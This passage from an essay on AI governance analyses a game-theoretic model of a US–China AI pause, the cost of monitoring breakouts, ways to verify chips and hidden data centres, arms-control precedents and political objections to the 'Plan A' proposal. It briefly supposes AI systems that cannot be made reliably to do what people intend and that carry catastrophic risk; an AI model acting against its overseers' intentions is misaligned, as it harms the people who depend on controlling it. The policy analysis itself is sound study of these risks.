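| Spends 5% of its computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% |
| Does its research with models from some months earlier | 87% |
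| Slows down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling | 97% |

The last two policies would lower the risk from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 if there were no foreign rival. When there is one, they make the world less safe, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when its systems are most capable, and let the rival catch up, with systems that are as powerful but less safe. The common rule in Gan's earlier paper, under which American labs would devote only 0.06 per cent of their computing power to capability, would let a foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. They would have to devote about 0.85 per cent to keep the lead.

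These results depend heavily on assuming that the first country to finish the takeoff somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

### The price of a mutual pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, and both can continue safety research. On the same assumption, a three-year pause that both respect lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2.3 per cent. But each would do better by secretly continuing while the other paused, which is called a breakout. Gan assigns a country a payoff of 3.2 for a breakout that its rival doesn't answer, 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances.

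Inspectors discover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. The discovery is useful only if it comes within the response window *w*, which for a breakout by the follower is the time it needs to catch up. The chance of this is 1 − exp(−*mw*). The other country then restarts, and both are back in a race. A breakout doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − exp(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × exp(−*mw*),

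which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race. The bargain can therefore hold only while enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs each country no more than 1.5. In this example, that requires a response window of at least 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months but shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every 12 months. A rival that breaks out in month 24 would face the same gap as on the first day, but would start its research with four times the capacity.

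| Months into the pause | Months the rival needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If the agreement also includes verified commitments by both to the same safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the bargain can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the bargain can last until month 31.8, when too little of the three-year pause remains for a rival to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the bargain cannot start. It also cannot start at the base cost if the rival has as much computing power as the leader, because the rival would then catch up in 4.4 months.

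These dates depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan reuses the takeoff scenario from the earlier paper and chooses the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and a fixed 12-month window for discovering a breakout by the leader. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though in the model's timeline a leader that waited the full three years would still finish the takeoff first.

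The game also sets a low standard for deterrence. Inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time, which leaves the cheater a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting the cheater's chance to 10 per cent on the first day would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that fears domination would probably want the higher standard.

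Fear of an accident can also weaken the agreement. If governments believed that a race carried the 80 per cent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after discovering a breakout by its rival. The rival would know this, so inspections could not deter it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research.

Plan A's five-year pause would run well past all of these dates. But Gan assumes a cheater can use all its research capacity, which keeps growing. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only hidden chips, and auditors in the factories would try to keep new ones from reaching it. If they succeeded, the response window would shrink more slowly, so an agreement covering the supply of chips might last much longer than one covering only their use.

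### Counting chips and finding the rest

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, since nobody can build frontier AI without it. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owner says, and that there are no undeclared ones.

The first steps need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also be built to answer a coded message from a known location, which would show roughly where they are. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Barnett thinks this feature would have to be always on and hard to tamper with, and it would not cover chips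 already in use.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem because a country can show inspectors what it has but can't easily prove that it has nothing else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to look for violations. Some, such as satellite images, customs records and whistleblower reports, don't need the country's permission. Others require access for inspectors or changes to the chips. With cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal, but 10,000 draw about 14 megawatts, which could be mistaken for a factory's power use.

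The missing 1.5 per cent in Plan A could therefore matter. If a country had, hypothetically, two million advanced chips, it could hide 30,000. If those were H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would need about two months to do as much computation as Epoch estimates went into training GPT-5. The claim that a hidden project would need more than a decade could still be right, because the danger in the scenario comes from systems far beyond GPT-5. But the claim depends on how quickly methods improve, which is very uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

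Inspectors also have to arrive before a country has trained a dangerous model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that it can then run on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small drive, and nobody knows how to prove that an owner has deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and continued progress in training methods.

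### What inspectors would learn

Even in a declared data centre, an inspector has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. One method is to limit the connections between racks of chips. Training normally requires racks to exchange very large updates, while a model answering questions mostly sends text. Sending an update of a trillion one-byte numbers over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. This method reveals little about the model, but researchers are already finding ways to train with much less communication, which could make the limit less effective.

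Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the computations. If they check one in every 1,000, a country that runs 3,000 forbidden computations has a 95 per cent chance of being caught. But if the inspectors use their own computers, they may learn how the model works and read its users' messages. If they use the host's computers, they have to trust those machines. Cryptographic proofs could in principle confirm a result without revealing the model, but in one researcher's small trials they took more than a million times as long as the original computation. That might still be practical for a tiny sample.

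Inspectors would learn least if the host switched its chips off and let them confirm it. Barnett regards this as a last resort because the country would lose all the income from its chips. The better methods aren't ready, and Plan A allows one or two years to develop them. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that CAISI and industry form a consortium to build and test them. An agreement reached in a sudden crisis might have to start with cameras and disconnected chips.

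### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem explains why most rivals arm instead of agreeing not to. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each side that the other is complying. But inspectors who see that much may also learn where the country they inspect is weak and how to attack it. If one country needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

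Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this danger. In the model, a country can spend up to the value of its gain from the pause on inspections. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a government may refuse inspections it could easily afford, so Gan's dates are too optimistic in this respect.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) shows that rivals can sometimes check and keep an agreement to limit weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1991, and it limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. By the end of 2001, the United States and Russia had both met the limits. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the treaty dealt with large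 objects that satellites could see and took effect only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty, partly because it feared they would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. That concern is very close to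 Coe and Vaynman's argument.

AI chips are more like missiles, since a few factories make them and inspectors can count them without learning what a model does. Research is more like biology. A small group can do it in an ordinary building, and the same work can serve peaceful and forbidden purposes. A limit on chips therefore has a better precedent than a limit on research, but as training gets cheaper, a limit on chips may not last unless research is limited too. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers and notes that few people can do frontier research, so others might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. That protection would weaken once AI systems could do the research themselves.

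### The political objections

The American government supports neither proposal. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to watch it". Plan A would be an agreement between two countries, not a world regulator, but its whole purpose is to control AI, so his statement rules it out too.

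Supporters can answer that the policy may change. Plan A's agreement comes in 2029, the year the next president takes office. Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow intrusive inspections today, but thinks they might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe. VOA also quotes a post by Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, though one member is far from a majority.

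A government that signs an agreement may later leave it. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Russia suspended New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Both agreements ended for political reasons, not because anyone discovered secret cheating. *Introducing Plan A* concludes from how long these agreements lasted that the two countries should finish what they need to do within a decade or two. But the plan's lead proponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, allows in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the pause may have to continue indefinitely if researchers can't make AI reliably do what people intend.

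China would need a reason to join as well. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. That is plausible only if the terms produce a tie. In Gan's game, the bargain fails at month 18.9 if the leader can expect half of strategic control, but at month 10.8 if it can expect 55 per cent, because the follower then gains less from cooperating. American officials who want to keep the largest possible lead would therefore find it harder to get a lasting agreement.

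Other critics object to the slowdown itself. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and in the scenario the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown. That reply will persuade only people who already expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful, because anyone who expects ordinary progress will see the slowdown as a certain loss and doubt the danger it is meant to prevent.

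A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep control of AI, because a government worried enough to make such an agreement with China would probably take them over. The reader may be right, and verification would then be harder because inspectors would be asking to see military laboratories. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent.
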